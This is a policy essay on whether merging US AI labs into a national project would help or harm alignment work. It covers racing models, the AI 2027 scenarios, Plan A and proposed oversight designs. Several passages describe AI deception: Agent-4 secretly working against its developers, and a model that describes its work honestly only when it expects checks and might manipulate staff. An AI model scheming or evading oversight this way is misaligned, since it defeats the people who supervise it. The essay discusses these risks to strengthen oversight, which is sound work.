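Aschenbrenner thinks at least one private lab would abandon safety to win, and that the others could use some of their lead for alignment only if they all agreed to. He doubts that regulators could move fast enough to help. He imagines a week in which the alignment tests on a new system look ambiguous and a three-month delay would make researchers more confident. In the same week, spies report that China has stolen the model's weights and is racing ahead. He wants a single chain of command to weigh both facts together, because a company might never see the intelligence report.

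A single chain of command could still make the wrong choice. Aschenbrenner writes that he is "not confident that a government project would be competent" at such decisions, only that leaving them to startups is worse. He mainly argues that a government project is coming whether people like it or not. If so, he would rather it began a couple of years before the crisis, so that officials had time to learn the subject and build a merged lab that worked. A government that stepped in at the last moment would have to merge the labs while making the hardest safety decisions.

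### The two endings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a scenario developed partly through about 25 tabletop exercises, describes such a project in detail. In autumn 2027 a fictional American company, OpenBrain, is using an AI called Agent-4 that is better at AI research than any human. The company is two months ahead of a Chinese lab, and its alignment researchers have circumstantial evidence that Agent-4 is working against them. After someone leaks a memo by the researchers to the press, the government puts its own officials on a joint oversight committee with the company's leaders, and the researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4.

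The scenario then splits into two endings. In the race ending, the committee carries on and the story ends in human extinction. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes six to four to slow down and reassess.

OpenBrain then vets and brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which multiplies its expertise by five. The enlarged team isolates copies of Agent-4 and asks each one the same questions about its earlier research. Because the copies can't coordinate their answers, they contradict one another, and the team finds enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement reasons in English that people can read. It is also less capable, speeding up AI research 20 times instead of 70, and OpenBrain loses its lead.

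To win the lead back, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the most advanced AI work of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. The companies' leaders agree in return for places in the project. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%, while the Chinese lab has 10%. Hundreds more alignment researchers join, and by early 2028 the project is pulling ahead again with models that seem to be aligned.

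The merger contributes less in this story than the argument for a national project requires. The committee decides to slow down before it absorbs any other company, and it is worried about China rather than OpenBrain's American competitors, which are further behind. The merger therefore replaces a lead that the project has already given up. The alignment team grows because outsiders get in quickly, whereas in reality a clearance for a contractor's employee takes most of a year. Vetting has worse effects in an earlier episode of *AI 2027*. When a Pentagon contract requires clearances for everyone who works on the models, OpenBrain sidelines or fires some non-Americans, along with people sympathetic to AI safety who might become whistleblowers.

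The project has five times the compute of its Chinese rival but still runs short of time for safety work. When it reaches superintelligence in April 2028, AI systems have written most of the safety case. Some people plead for a longer delay, but they are refused because the Chinese lab is close behind. A committee of ten to twenty executives and officials ends up controlling the superintelligence.

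*AI 2027* does not recommend this route. It favors slowing down over racing, but it does not endorse many of the other choices in its slowdown ending, which is meant to show a more hopeful way events could go from the same starting point. It also acknowledges that "much of this is guesswork". The story shows that a merger and a pause could happen together, but it can't show how likely that is.

### A model of the race

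*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of success, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.4 has a 40% chance of building an AI that works and a 60% chance of causing a disaster.

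Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards that team. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by *D*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the second team can win only by choosing a level below *s* − *D*. Its chance of success would then be just under *s* − *D*, so overtaking is worth about that much to it. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the second team. It will stay behind as long as

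*s* − *D* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), or, after rearranging, *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the second team to overtake it, so it chooses a safety level of *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is greater than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 minus that level, which matches the paper's result.

For example, take two American labs with a lead of 0.2 between them and an enmity of 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the second lab could overtake it by choosing a level just under 0.4. Overtaking would be worth almost 0.4 to the second lab, compared with 0.3 for staying behind, so it would overtake. If the leader chose 0.4 instead, both options would be worth 0.2, and the second lab would have no reason to overtake. The table uses invented numbers to compare this race with two that might follow a merger, in which the nearest rival is foreign and the enmity is greater.

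| Nearest rival | Lead (*D*) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another American lab, before a merger | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 60% |
| A foreign project, well behind | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 50% |
| A foreign project, close behind | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |

A merger helps in this model only if the lead over the nearest rival grows by a larger factor than enmity does. Here enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.8, a factor of 1.6, so the lead has to grow from 0.2 to more than 0.32.

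The last row is less straightforward because the foreign project also existed before the merger. A leader with several rivals has to discourage all of them, so the leader's safety level depends on the rival with the smallest *D*/*e*. If the foreign project was only 0.2 behind before the merger, it was already limiting the leader's safety level to 0.25, and merging the American labs would change nothing. The risk rises from 60% to 75% only if the merger prompts the foreign project to catch up. The original model can't represent this because it gives every team the same enmity towards every other.

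Armstrong and colleagues favour mergers because the gap between first and second place is typically wider when there are fewer teams. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.6 and enmity is 0.8, the average risk is 87.5% with five teams and 75% with two. They also found, to their surprise, that the race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. If the same two teams knew nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, the risk would be 62.5%. A team that can see a rival close behind has more reason to cut corners on safety than one that can only guess. A national project that spied on foreign rivals and was spied on by them would be closer to the case where capabilities are known.

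The model leaves out most of what a takeover would do to an alignment team. In the model, a team becomes safer simply by deciding to, but a real project also needs people who know how. Suppose a merger allows a safety level of 0.5, but vetting and resignations make the alignment team a quarter less effective. The project then achieves only 0.375, and the risk is 62.5%, slightly higher than the 60% before the merger. A loss of one fifth would exactly cancel the benefit, and losses at the weapons laboratories ranged from about 6% to 77%. The safety level could fall further if the new owner also moved researchers to problems that mattered more to a security agency.

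The model also omits theft and agreements between rivals. The race ends when someone builds the first AI, and the model does not cover what the winner does with it.

### Would a merger lengthen the lead?

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought concluded that a single project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, though they were very uncertain. They agreed that it would reduce racing between Western companies. They also agreed that pooling compute could speed up American development, and that this could make the race less intense because a country that is further ahead has more room to slow down later.

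But China might respond to a merger of American labs by merging its own, and might do it better. It might also try harder to steal the model weights, or blockade Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips. Some strategists expect rivals to sabotage any country that tries to dominate AI, with anything from interference with training runs to strikes on data centres. One giant project would be a more obvious target than several companies.

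The merged project might also be slow. Hadshar and Davidson expect more bureaucracy and fewer new ideas, since competing labs try different approaches and a single project may settle on one. But frontier training runs need enormous numbers of chips, and a project with several companies' chips could run experiments too large for any one of them. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

In reply, supporters of a merger can argue that China will centralize anyway, so an American merger would not provoke it to do so. In *AI 2027*, Beijing starts merging its labs more than a year before Washington does. Supporters can also argue that China lacks the chips to catch up. Hadshar and Davidson accept that this could prove them wrong, since a merger would lengthen the American lead if China had too little compute to respond.

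A government could try to lengthen the lead without merging the labs. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes a proposal to extend the American lead over China to buy time for managing risks. Tighter chip export controls might do that, and better security certainly would if it stopped a theft. Neither requires an alignment researcher to change employers. The case for a merger therefore depends on how much time it would add beyond what these measures could achieve.

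### Would the project spend its lead on safety?

A longer lead does not help alignment if the project uses the extra time to get further ahead. Hadshar and Davidson point out that a government that had merged the labs to beat China would find it politically hard to stop halfway, even with time to spare. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called in 2024 for a programme like the Manhattan Project dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. An official who had asked Congress for trillions of dollars to win that race would have to explain to the members who approved the money why the project was pausing for six months.

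The head of a national project would have some advantages over a lab's chief executive, who answers to investors and can't see classified intelligence about Chinese AI work. If intelligence showed that the nearest rival was a year behind, the project could pause with some confidence. But intelligence agencies might also overestimate the rival, as American officials overestimated Soviet missile numbers in the late 1950s, and the project would then hurry unnecessarily.

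Competition can also make labs safer. Rival labs look for faults in one another's models, publish safety research to appear responsible, and try to sell products that customers can trust. A national project would lose these incentives. Anthropic and OpenAI admitted embedded evaluators perhaps partly because each wanted to look at least as responsible as the other, although both were also facing heavy criticism.

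Sceptics think this kind of competition mostly rewards appearances. Customers notice when a model deletes their files, but they can't tell whether it would deceive its developers in a situation that has not yet come up. Labs also tend to keep their most commercially useful safety methods to themselves. Hadshar and Davidson do not claim that competition does more good than harm. They compare a national project with well-regulated private labs, and expect regulators to be able to curb the worst of the racing. Aschenbrenner compares a national project with startups that nobody controls. Much of their disagreement comes from what each expects to happen without a merger.

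### Does each extra project add another risk?

One reply to Hadshar and Davidson compares building a powerful AI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains some deadly ones. If each project has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 14% with three projects and 23% with five. The argument holds even if the projects aren't racing, because each one still draws from the urn. It assumes that attack is easier than defence, so that a well-behaved AI could not undo the damage done by a dangerous one.

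People who favor several projects draw the opposite conclusion from the example. Suppose each of five labs has an independent 40% chance of finding a reliable way to align its AI. The chance that at least one succeeds is 92%, compared with 40% for a single project. The successful lab could share its method, or use its AI to find out whether the other labs' AIs were dangerous. But the chance that at least one of the five fails is 99%. Five labs are therefore very likely to produce both a solution and a dangerous system, and the outcome depends on which of the two has more effect.

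If one lab showed convincingly that ordinary training produced a scheming model, and showed how to prevent it, the fix would probably spread, because regulators could require the other labs to adopt it. Spreading a fix this way becomes harder once a single misaligned system can do irreversible harm within days. The case for several projects is therefore stronger for the next few years of research than for when somebody builds a superintelligence.

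Both calculations treat the labs' results as independent, but they are correlated because the labs train their models in similar ways and hire from one another. A method that fails at one lab is likely to fail at others. This reduces both the benefit and the danger of extra attempts. A merger would not necessarily reduce the number of attempts either, since a national project that trained five new models in a year would take as many risks as five labs that trained one each.

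The same arithmetic applies to theft. If a foreign spy agency has a 50% chance of stealing the weights from a single project, but a 33% chance against each of three smaller ones, having three projects raises its chance of stealing at least one model to 70%. A government could reduce this risk by protecting private labs as well as it would protect its own project. Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why it couldn't, but they note that they are not security experts.

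### Concentration of power

Hadshar and Davidson think the decisive objection to a single project is that it would hold too much power. No other Western lab would have the expertise or the motive to expose its misconduct. The public would get advanced AI later and on worse terms, because nobody would be competing to sell it. A president has time to deal closely with only a few organizations, so a single project would become more entangled with the White House than any one of several labs would. All of this would make it easier for a small group to seize control of the country.

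Aschenbrenner thinks private control of superintelligence would be more dangerous than government control. A chief executive who alone controlled it might be able to overthrow the government, and might not need employees' help because AI would by then do so much of the work. Like other supporters of state control, he would rather trust courts and elections than the boards of AI companies. He argues that nobody tries to keep the government's nuclear weapons in check by giving several companies their own arsenals.

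A national project could be designed to spread some of its power. It could train the models and let many companies adapt them and sell access, and Congress could limit how it spent its money. Hadshar and Davidson like these ideas but doubt they would last. Private labs sell access to their best models because they would go bankrupt otherwise, while the project would do so only as long as its leaders kept the policy.

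Readers will weigh the danger of concentrated power against the danger of misaligned AI according to how likely each seems. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of doom from misalignment below 10%. Kokotajlo thinks that, under current conditions, AI systems are more likely than not to turn on people. Someone who shares Kokotajlo's view might accept a good deal of concentrated power for a better chance of solving alignment, if a merger did improve that chance.

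### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, a proposal that tries to gain time without concentrating power. It recommends, rather than forecasts, that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would slow research, make labs disclose more and spread power across more companies and countries.

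The plan's name comes from a ranking that Marsh explained in *Early US policy priorities for AGI* before the group published it. Plan A is an international agreement. Under Plan B, the US government has no such agreement, so it builds a lead of at least a year by cooperating with willing labs and sabotaging hostile ones. It then uses that lead for automated alignment research. Plan C leaves the work to companies that are somewhat worried about alignment, and Plan D leaves it to companies that are not. A national project that pauses for safety is a version of Plan B. Marsh ranks it well below Plan A and well above Plans C and D.

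Marsh mainly objects that Plan B has no good ending. Once the United States was far ahead, it could impose its will on China, hand control to AI systems it might not be able to trust, or try to negotiate after years of hostility. China could see any of this coming and start a war first. The pseudonymous writer Gwern makes a similar point about the atomic bomb in *Winning arms races*. The United States got the bomb first, which made its rivals want one, but it had no plan for staying ahead that it was willing to carry out. Gwern says that hoping an advanced AI would suggest a way out is "not a plan".

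Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who contributed to both scenarios, describes how the agreement would work. The two countries would track down an estimated 98.5% of existing AI chips, move them to data centres that each side could inspect, and control the supply of new ones. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek would keep training models under a shared ceiling on capability, which both countries would raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they would pause at roughly the level of the best human experts and use those models, under close guard, to work on alignment. The group estimates that a country cheating with the hidden 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

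Labs would also have to publish their training methods and alignment techniques. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, explains that several companies in several countries would be allowed to reach similar levels, so that no single project built an overwhelming lead. This is close to the opposite of a national project. The plan also contradicts the racing model's conclusion about information. The model assumes that rivals can't make agreements, while the plan needs openness so that each side can check that the other is keeping an agreement.

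Plan A would disrupt alignment teams less than a merger would. Team members would keep their employers and colleagues, and outside researchers would learn more about the newest models than they do now. But governments would decide how capable a model could be. That is the most important decision a frontier lab makes, so Plan A would itself be a form of binding direction. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that government control would stop there, arguing that officials who believed superintelligence was near and as dangerous as the plan assumes would never leave it in private hands.

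According to the interview produced by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the people who wrote the plan give it, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists the claims that America would never agree and that China would never agree among the main criticisms. The two governments might also begin with an open version of the plan and turn it into something authoritarian. One of the plan's defenders conceded this in an online debate about *AI 2040*, but argued that the alternatives carry the same danger.

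### Allied and international projects

A national project could also include other democracies. Aschenbrenner suggests a pact like the 1943 Quebec Agreement, in which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use the bomb without each other's consent. Britain would bring Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea would bring parts of the chip supply chain, and each partner would be some check on the others. He would offer other countries a share of the peaceful benefits if they agreed not to build superintelligence and accepted safety rules.

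An alliance could solve part of the staffing problem, because British researchers in London might keep their access to the models. The Quebec Agreement is a discouraging precedent, though. In 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which ended most of the cooperation under the agreement, and British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos had to continue at home without American help. Alignment researchers from an allied country would want their access written into a treaty that was hard to cancel.

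A project that included China would ease the race further. In the racing model, reducing enmity works as well as lengthening the lead. If the American project is 0.2 ahead and enmity falls from 0.8 to 0.2, its safety level rises from 0.25 to 1, and the race stops causing disasters. Diplomats in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* discuss merging both countries' research into one international project, or creating an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, but neither government is willing to be seen giving in. A single world project would have no outside competitor, so Hadshar and Davidson's worry about concentrated power would apply even more strongly unless its members could restrain one another.

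### A break-even sum

Whether a merger gives the alignment team more time depends on how much it lengthens the safety margin and how much work the team loses in the transfer. Suppose the leading American lab is one month ahead of its nearest domestic competitor and three months ahead of China. Its safety margin is one month, and we assume the lab uses all of it. A merger removes the domestic competitor, which raises the margin to three months, and pooled compute adds two more. The margin is now five months, four more than before.

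The table converts the losses from the earlier vetting example into months of the whole team's work. As before, it assumes that nobody resigns. It also assumes that other researchers keep training new models during the transfer, and that the team is back to full strength when the project pauses.

| How the transfer goes | Alignment work lost (months) | Net result if the project spends all five months on safety | Net result if it spends half |
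|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone returns after one month | 1.0 | +3.0 | +0.5 |
| Citizens return after one month, non-citizens excluded for the year | 5.4 | −1.4 | −3.9 |
| Citizens wait eight months, non-citizens excluded for the year | 9.6 | −5.6 | −8.1 |

With these numbers, the merger gives the alignment team more time only if the transfer is quick. If citizens have to wait eight months, the project would need a lead of more than ten months, over three times the lab's original lead, to give the team as much time as it would have had without the merger.

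However, better AI assistants may let the team do more in a month of the later pause than in a month lost during the transfer. If the team could do twice as much, the four extra months would count as eight. The middle row would then change from a loss of 1.4 months to a gain of 2.6, while the bottom row would still show a loss of 1.6. This supports Aschenbrenner's preference for starting early, when each lost month means less lost work. If the government waited until AI systems were doing most of the research, the months lost during the transfer would be highly productive ones too.

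Even a positive result would not mean the project had enough time. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that solving alignment would probably take more than a year, partly because researchers may have to halt and start again several times. If that is right, three extra months would help but leave the project well short, and only a much longer lead or an agreement with China would provide the rest of the time. If a few months are enough, the speed of the transfer could determine whether the project has them. In this example, a fast transfer saves 8.6 months of alignment work compared with a slow one, more than twice what the merger adds to the safety margin.

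## How a national project could be designed to protect its alignment team

A government that merged the labs would have to decide how quickly to move the researchers, who could stop a training run, who could restart it, and what happened to a researcher who objected. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse proposes answers in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, which draws on interviews with specialists in AI safety and governance. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralize AI development and focuses on reducing the dangers if it does.

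### The seven safety features

Under this design, technical staff would have to report dangerous capabilities and would have a protected way to object to decisions. Any of them could stop a training run in an emergency. A civilian board of experts, with legal authority from Congress, would approve or refuse each major step. An internal audit team would check whether the safety rules were working, and a separate risk monitoring team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each stage. A geopolitics division would track foreign rivals and plan for crises such as a stolen model or an attempted coup. Another group, outside the core project, would develop ways to verify international agreements on AI. The project would also have a plan, approved by the board, for how far AI systems could take over the research.

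Some of these divisions would protect the alignment team indirectly. People building a model have a reason to exaggerate how close a rival is, so Hastings-Woodhouse would keep them out of the intelligence work. The verification group could be based in a national laboratory with lighter clearance rules, so it might also employ alignment researchers whom the core project had excluded, though many would have to change research topics.

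The alignment staff would work in several sub-teams, each with its own research agenda, because nobody knows which approach will succeed. The sub-teams would meet regularly and could merge if one approach looked especially promising. A government that merged three labs could keep each lab's alignment group intact as a sub-team, preserving its working relationships. The groups would duplicate some work and have to share compute. They would also need to be in the same security compartment to compare results.

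### When the team has to report

Hastings-Woodhouse wants technical teams to report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, perhaps quarterly, and whenever a model shows one of a list of worrying capabilities. They would also report each time "effective compute" grew by a set factor. Effective compute is a measure of training that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. When Hastings-Woodhouse compared the labs' safety policies in 2025, the factor was two at OpenAI, four at Anthropic and six at Google DeepMind. If effective compute grew 64-fold, OpenAI's factor would trigger six reports, Anthropic's three and Google DeepMind's two.

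Combining the triggers is sensible because a quarterly report can come too late when progress is fast, and a list of dangerous capabilities can include only those that somebody has thought of.

A national project could model its emergency warnings on CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. A similar system would let an alignment researcher's warning reach the board and the White House at the same time, without waiting for a programme manager to pass it on.

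### A junior researcher stops a training run

Under Hastings-Woodhouse's design, a junior researcher can stop a large training run without first persuading a manager. The researcher might do this if transcripts from partway through the run showed that the model had begun to describe its work honestly only when it expected a person to check.

The researcher calls a designated contact, the only other person needed to carry out the halt. Senior colleagues take turns in this role, and whoever is on duty stays away from the model in case it has learned to manipulate people. Within about an hour, the researcher sends a written justification to the internal audit and risk monitoring teams. If those teams find the threat credible, they have several more hours to report it to the board and a senior official in the executive branch. The board then decides whether to extend the pause or resume training.

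The process could fail at the first step if the researcher is afraid of looking foolish. Hastings-Woodhouse points to workplaces that have tackled this fear. Toyota lets anyone on a production line stop the line by pulling a cord, and airlines train junior crew to challenge a captain. But a car worker can usually point to the faulty part, while the researcher has a few odd transcripts that might have an innocent explanation. An hour is too short to rule out such an explanation. If the reviewers demand proof of deception, they will restart most runs, so the rules should say how much evidence justifies keeping a run paused until morning.

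The contact might also hesitate to stop the run, since a senior employee probably cares about the project's schedule. A rule requiring the contact to stop the run before investigating would help. Even then, people elsewhere in the project could still use an earlier checkpoint with the same problem, so someone would also need the authority to suspend its use.

A spy or a disgruntled employee could abuse the power to stop a run. Hastings-Woodhouse considers letting staff only request a pause, but prefers letting them stop a run immediately because nobody can rule out a loss of control within hours. Honest false alarms might waste more training time than sabotage. If 300 people each raised one every two years, the project would halt 150 times a year. It would lose 300 hours, or about 3% of the year's training time, if each review took two hours, but 300 days if each took two days. Giving junior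 staff this power is therefore practical only if the project has good reviewers on call at night, and a takeover may leave it short of them.

### The safety case and the vote

The technical team would have to give the board a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that continuing was safe, before restarting the run. The team would have to explain why the model gave different accounts and show that the model had stopped deceiving people. Transcripts showing no deception would not be enough, because Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a hasty patch can reinforce bad behaviour.

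The board would also require a safety case before a model's initial training, before the further training that shapes its behaviour, before anyone used it inside the project, and before it got access to new systems or data. At each point, a supermajority would have to vote to proceed. Hastings-Woodhouse does not specify how large the supermajority must be. On a board of five, a two-thirds rule would require four votes, so two doubtful members could block the next step, compared with three under a simple majority.

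This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, which is the alignment team's best protection. But Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody may be able to write a watertight safety case for a very advanced model before training it, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause. Leaders who feared a rival would be tempted to accept a weaker case. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) include among the questions that still need research how a national project could recognize that its strategy was too dangerous. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt. Until somebody answers that question, board members could agree on the voting rule and still disagree about what evidence should make them vote no.

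The board is meant to judge technical safety and leave strategy to others, though Hastings-Woodhouse admits that the two overlap. Its members would be specialists in catastrophic AI risk or in testing defence technology. They would be appointed much like members of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at nuclear weapons sites. The president nominates up to five members of the nuclear board, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to one party. The Energy Department must respond to the nuclear board's recommendations but can reject them, whereas the AI board's decisions would be binding.

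The nuclear board's recent history shows the danger of vacancies. It needs three members to act formally, and a retirement in January 2025 left it with two, according to the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025). Shetty (2025) reported in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* that by December it had one, although its staff were still carrying out safety reviews. Congress's watchdog warned that after a year without a quorum the board could offer little more than nonbinding advice, the Spokesman-Review reported.

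An AI board in the same position could not approve anything. The project would stop or, more likely, officials would bypass the board. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) notes that a recent law stops most of that board's members from serving past the end of their terms. Congress could easily prevent part of the problem by letting members of an AI board stay until their successors arrive.

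### Limits on automated research

Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to set a hard limit on how much its AI systems may speed up research, because people have to check the results. If automation made development 30 times faster, the project might need at least 30 times as many hours of human review, or 600 reviewers where it had needed 20. Better tools could reduce that number, so the project could tie the limit to how much its reviewers can check. If AI assistance let them check four times as much, research could go four times as fast.

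Such a limit would also make alignment staff more valuable to officials, because losing reviewers would slow the entire project. But the limit would be hard to enforce, because nobody can measure the speed of research precisely and managers could comply on paper by shortening each review. The plan would also list the safety research that AI systems should do once they were capable of it, so that the alignment team would not have to start planning only after those systems arrived.

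### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's record on dissent

If the board restarted the run and the junior researcher still disagreed, the next step would be a formal dissent. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends the process at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear power plants, because that process has to resolve the objection. Some other government agencies only make sure that leaders hear about it.

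An employee or contractor of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) who disagrees with an established agency position can file a "differing professional opinion". A panel, normally of three people from outside the filer's chain of command, studies the issue. Under NRC (2023) rules, the panel only makes recommendations, and a senior manager decides and must give reasons. The filer can appeal, and can stay anonymous by having a manager act as a surrogate. A separate "non-concurrence" process covers objections to draft documents.

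Few people use either process. The NRC (2014) counted 28 differing professional opinions since 2004 and had decided 24 of them. The NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) gives later figures.

| Year | Differing professional opinions | Non-concurrences |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 3 | 12 |
| 2015 | 1 | 13 |
| 2016 | 4 | 22 |
| 2017 | 11 | 16 |
| 2018, to August | 4 | 4 |

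The agency makes thousands of decisions a year, so these numbers could mean that staff settle most disagreements informally or that they are afraid to file. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal review, cautions that the number of cases can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. It also found that people who filed objections mostly worried about whether the process worked, while the managers who decided them mostly worried about how much time it took.

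People who had used the processes gave very different accounts of them. In 2014 the NRC surveyed the 12 employees who had filed differing professional opinions and still worked there. All nine who replied said that management had heard their views, and seven thought the process had improved the final decision. The survey left out anyone who had quit, who might have been less happy. People who had filed non-concurrences reported much worse experiences in another survey. According to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014), 75% said they had received poor performance reviews afterwards, 63% felt excluded from work, and only 32% said the agency had fully considered their views.

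These are small groups describing their own experience. An audit by the agency's inspector general confirmed that several people's ratings had fallen after they filed non-concurrences, but could not show that filing was the reason. The audit is described in an internal study of reprisal, released in another NRC *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), which found about five formal reports of reprisal in three years but also that nobody kept a central record of them. In a 2015 survey, 77% of all employees thought it was safe to speak up, up from 45% in 1998, but about a third still believed that using the dissent processes harmed a career. Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, argues that the agency tolerated more fear among its own staff than it would have accepted at a power plant.

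An audit in 2000 by the NRC Office of the Inspector General noted that reviews in 1987, 1989 and 1994 had all found staff worried about reprisals. An AI project that copied the NRC's process would probably inherit this problem, and a surrogate could do little to hide a dissenter on a team of 60 where everyone knows who ran which experiment. Taking decisions about a dissenter's pay and clearance away from that person's managers might do more, as might keeping a central record of complaints, which the NRC lacked.

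The process was also far too slow for AI. Until this year, the NRC aimed to decide a differing professional opinion within 135 business days, about six months, and often missed that target. In March 2026 it cut the target to between 11 and 21 business days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Reviewers now work on a case full time, and a screening tool ranks cases by importance to safety. The NRC tested the new approach on two non-concurrences, which took an average of seven and a half business days.

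An AI project would need that speed, and should keep the disputed run paused while the panel works. Screening objections would be riskier than in the nuclear industry, because nuclear engineers have decades of operating experience to help them decide which are minor, while alignment researchers often disagree about this.

### Whistleblowers in a classified project

A researcher who lost the appeal could still legally take the warning to a few people outside the project. These are an inspector general, who investigates wrongdoing inside the government, and members of Congress entitled to receive the information. Someone who gives classified information to a journalist can go to prison, even if the warning is correct.

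A researcher with evidence of deception could take it to the Pentagon's inspector general or to Congress, but both routes have weaknesses. The defence secretary can stop the inspector general from investigating sensitive intelligence or military plans, but must tell Congress. Few members of Congress or their staff could judge whether a set of transcripts showed deception. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general with technical staff, like those Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the 2008 bank bailout. These staff could understand the researcher's evidence, provided they had access to every classified compartment.

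Contractors have legal protection if they report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". A researcher who only suspected that a model was deceptive might not meet that standard. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes protecting anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. The proposal would also explicitly extend whistleblower law to people who use a dissent process, whose current protection the government's Office of Special Counsel has called "untested".

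A manager could also retaliate by questioning the researcher's clearance, and in a classified project, losing clearance effectively means losing the job. The law forbids this retaliation, but courts largely leave clearance decisions to the executive branch, so the researcher would have to rely on a review by other officials.

### What could be settled before a takeover

Congress would have to create much of this structure, but the labs and the government could prepare in other ways while the labs are still private.

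A first step would be to get security clearances for a few key alignment researchers in advance. In the earlier example of a team of 60, clearing ten of the 36 citizens this way would save 80 researcher-months and reduce the first year's loss from 80% to 69%. More importantly, someone on the project's alignment staff would always be allowed to study each of its models. Agencies generally sponsor clearances only for people who need them for a particular job, so the lab would need some classified work first. The ten would also learn things they could not tell their colleagues, and non-citizens would gain nothing. OpenAI has taken a step in this direction, saying in February 2026 that cleared safety and alignment researchers would be involved in its work for the Pentagon.

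The government could also hire a contractor to run the project, as it does at 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories. Researchers would then work for a non-government employer with its own directors and lawyers, which could pay more than the federal scale. If the contractor was the original lab, the alignment team might not have to change employers. This arrangement would reduce resignations over pay and working conditions, but probably not over military work, because officials would still set the mission and the budget. The government would have to pay the contractor a fee, and it could later replace the contractor, as it did at Los Alamos and Livermore, which would put the staff through a second change of control.

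A reserved share of compute would protect the team from managers who wanted every chip for the next model, though it would also slow work on that model. OpenAI's 2023 promise to its Superalignment team did not prevent shortages, and it applied only to compute the company had already secured. If a company's compute doubles every year, a fifth of today's total is a twentieth of the total two years later. A better agreement would reserve a share of whatever compute the project owned at the time, let the head of alignment decide how to use it, and give an auditor access to the usage records.

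Retention terms would compensate employees for the shares they lose in a takeover. If 60 researchers each held $5 million in unvested shares, replacing those shares over three years would cost $100 million a year. That is a lot for a government payroll but little compared with the cost of a frontier lab's computers. The guarantees of jobs and pay at Los Alamos in 2006 are a partial precedent. The payments should not depend on a manager's opinion of the researcher's loyalty, because that would discourage dissent. A drawback of any retention payment is that it could keep people who no longer care about the work.

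Finally, the team could write a handover plan that lists the fixes that had failed, the test results that researchers did not trust, and the engineers who understood each system. To check the plan, the team could ask a colleague from another department to repeat an important test using only what it contains. Writing it would take senior researchers away from their work for weeks, and they would have to update it for each new model. It would also be valuable to a spy. Large American banks already have to write "living wills" that explain how to wind them up in a crisis, and regulators have sent some back as inadequate. A handover plan would also leave out anything the researchers don't realize they know, as the Fogbank case showed.

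### Could the government drop its own safeguards?

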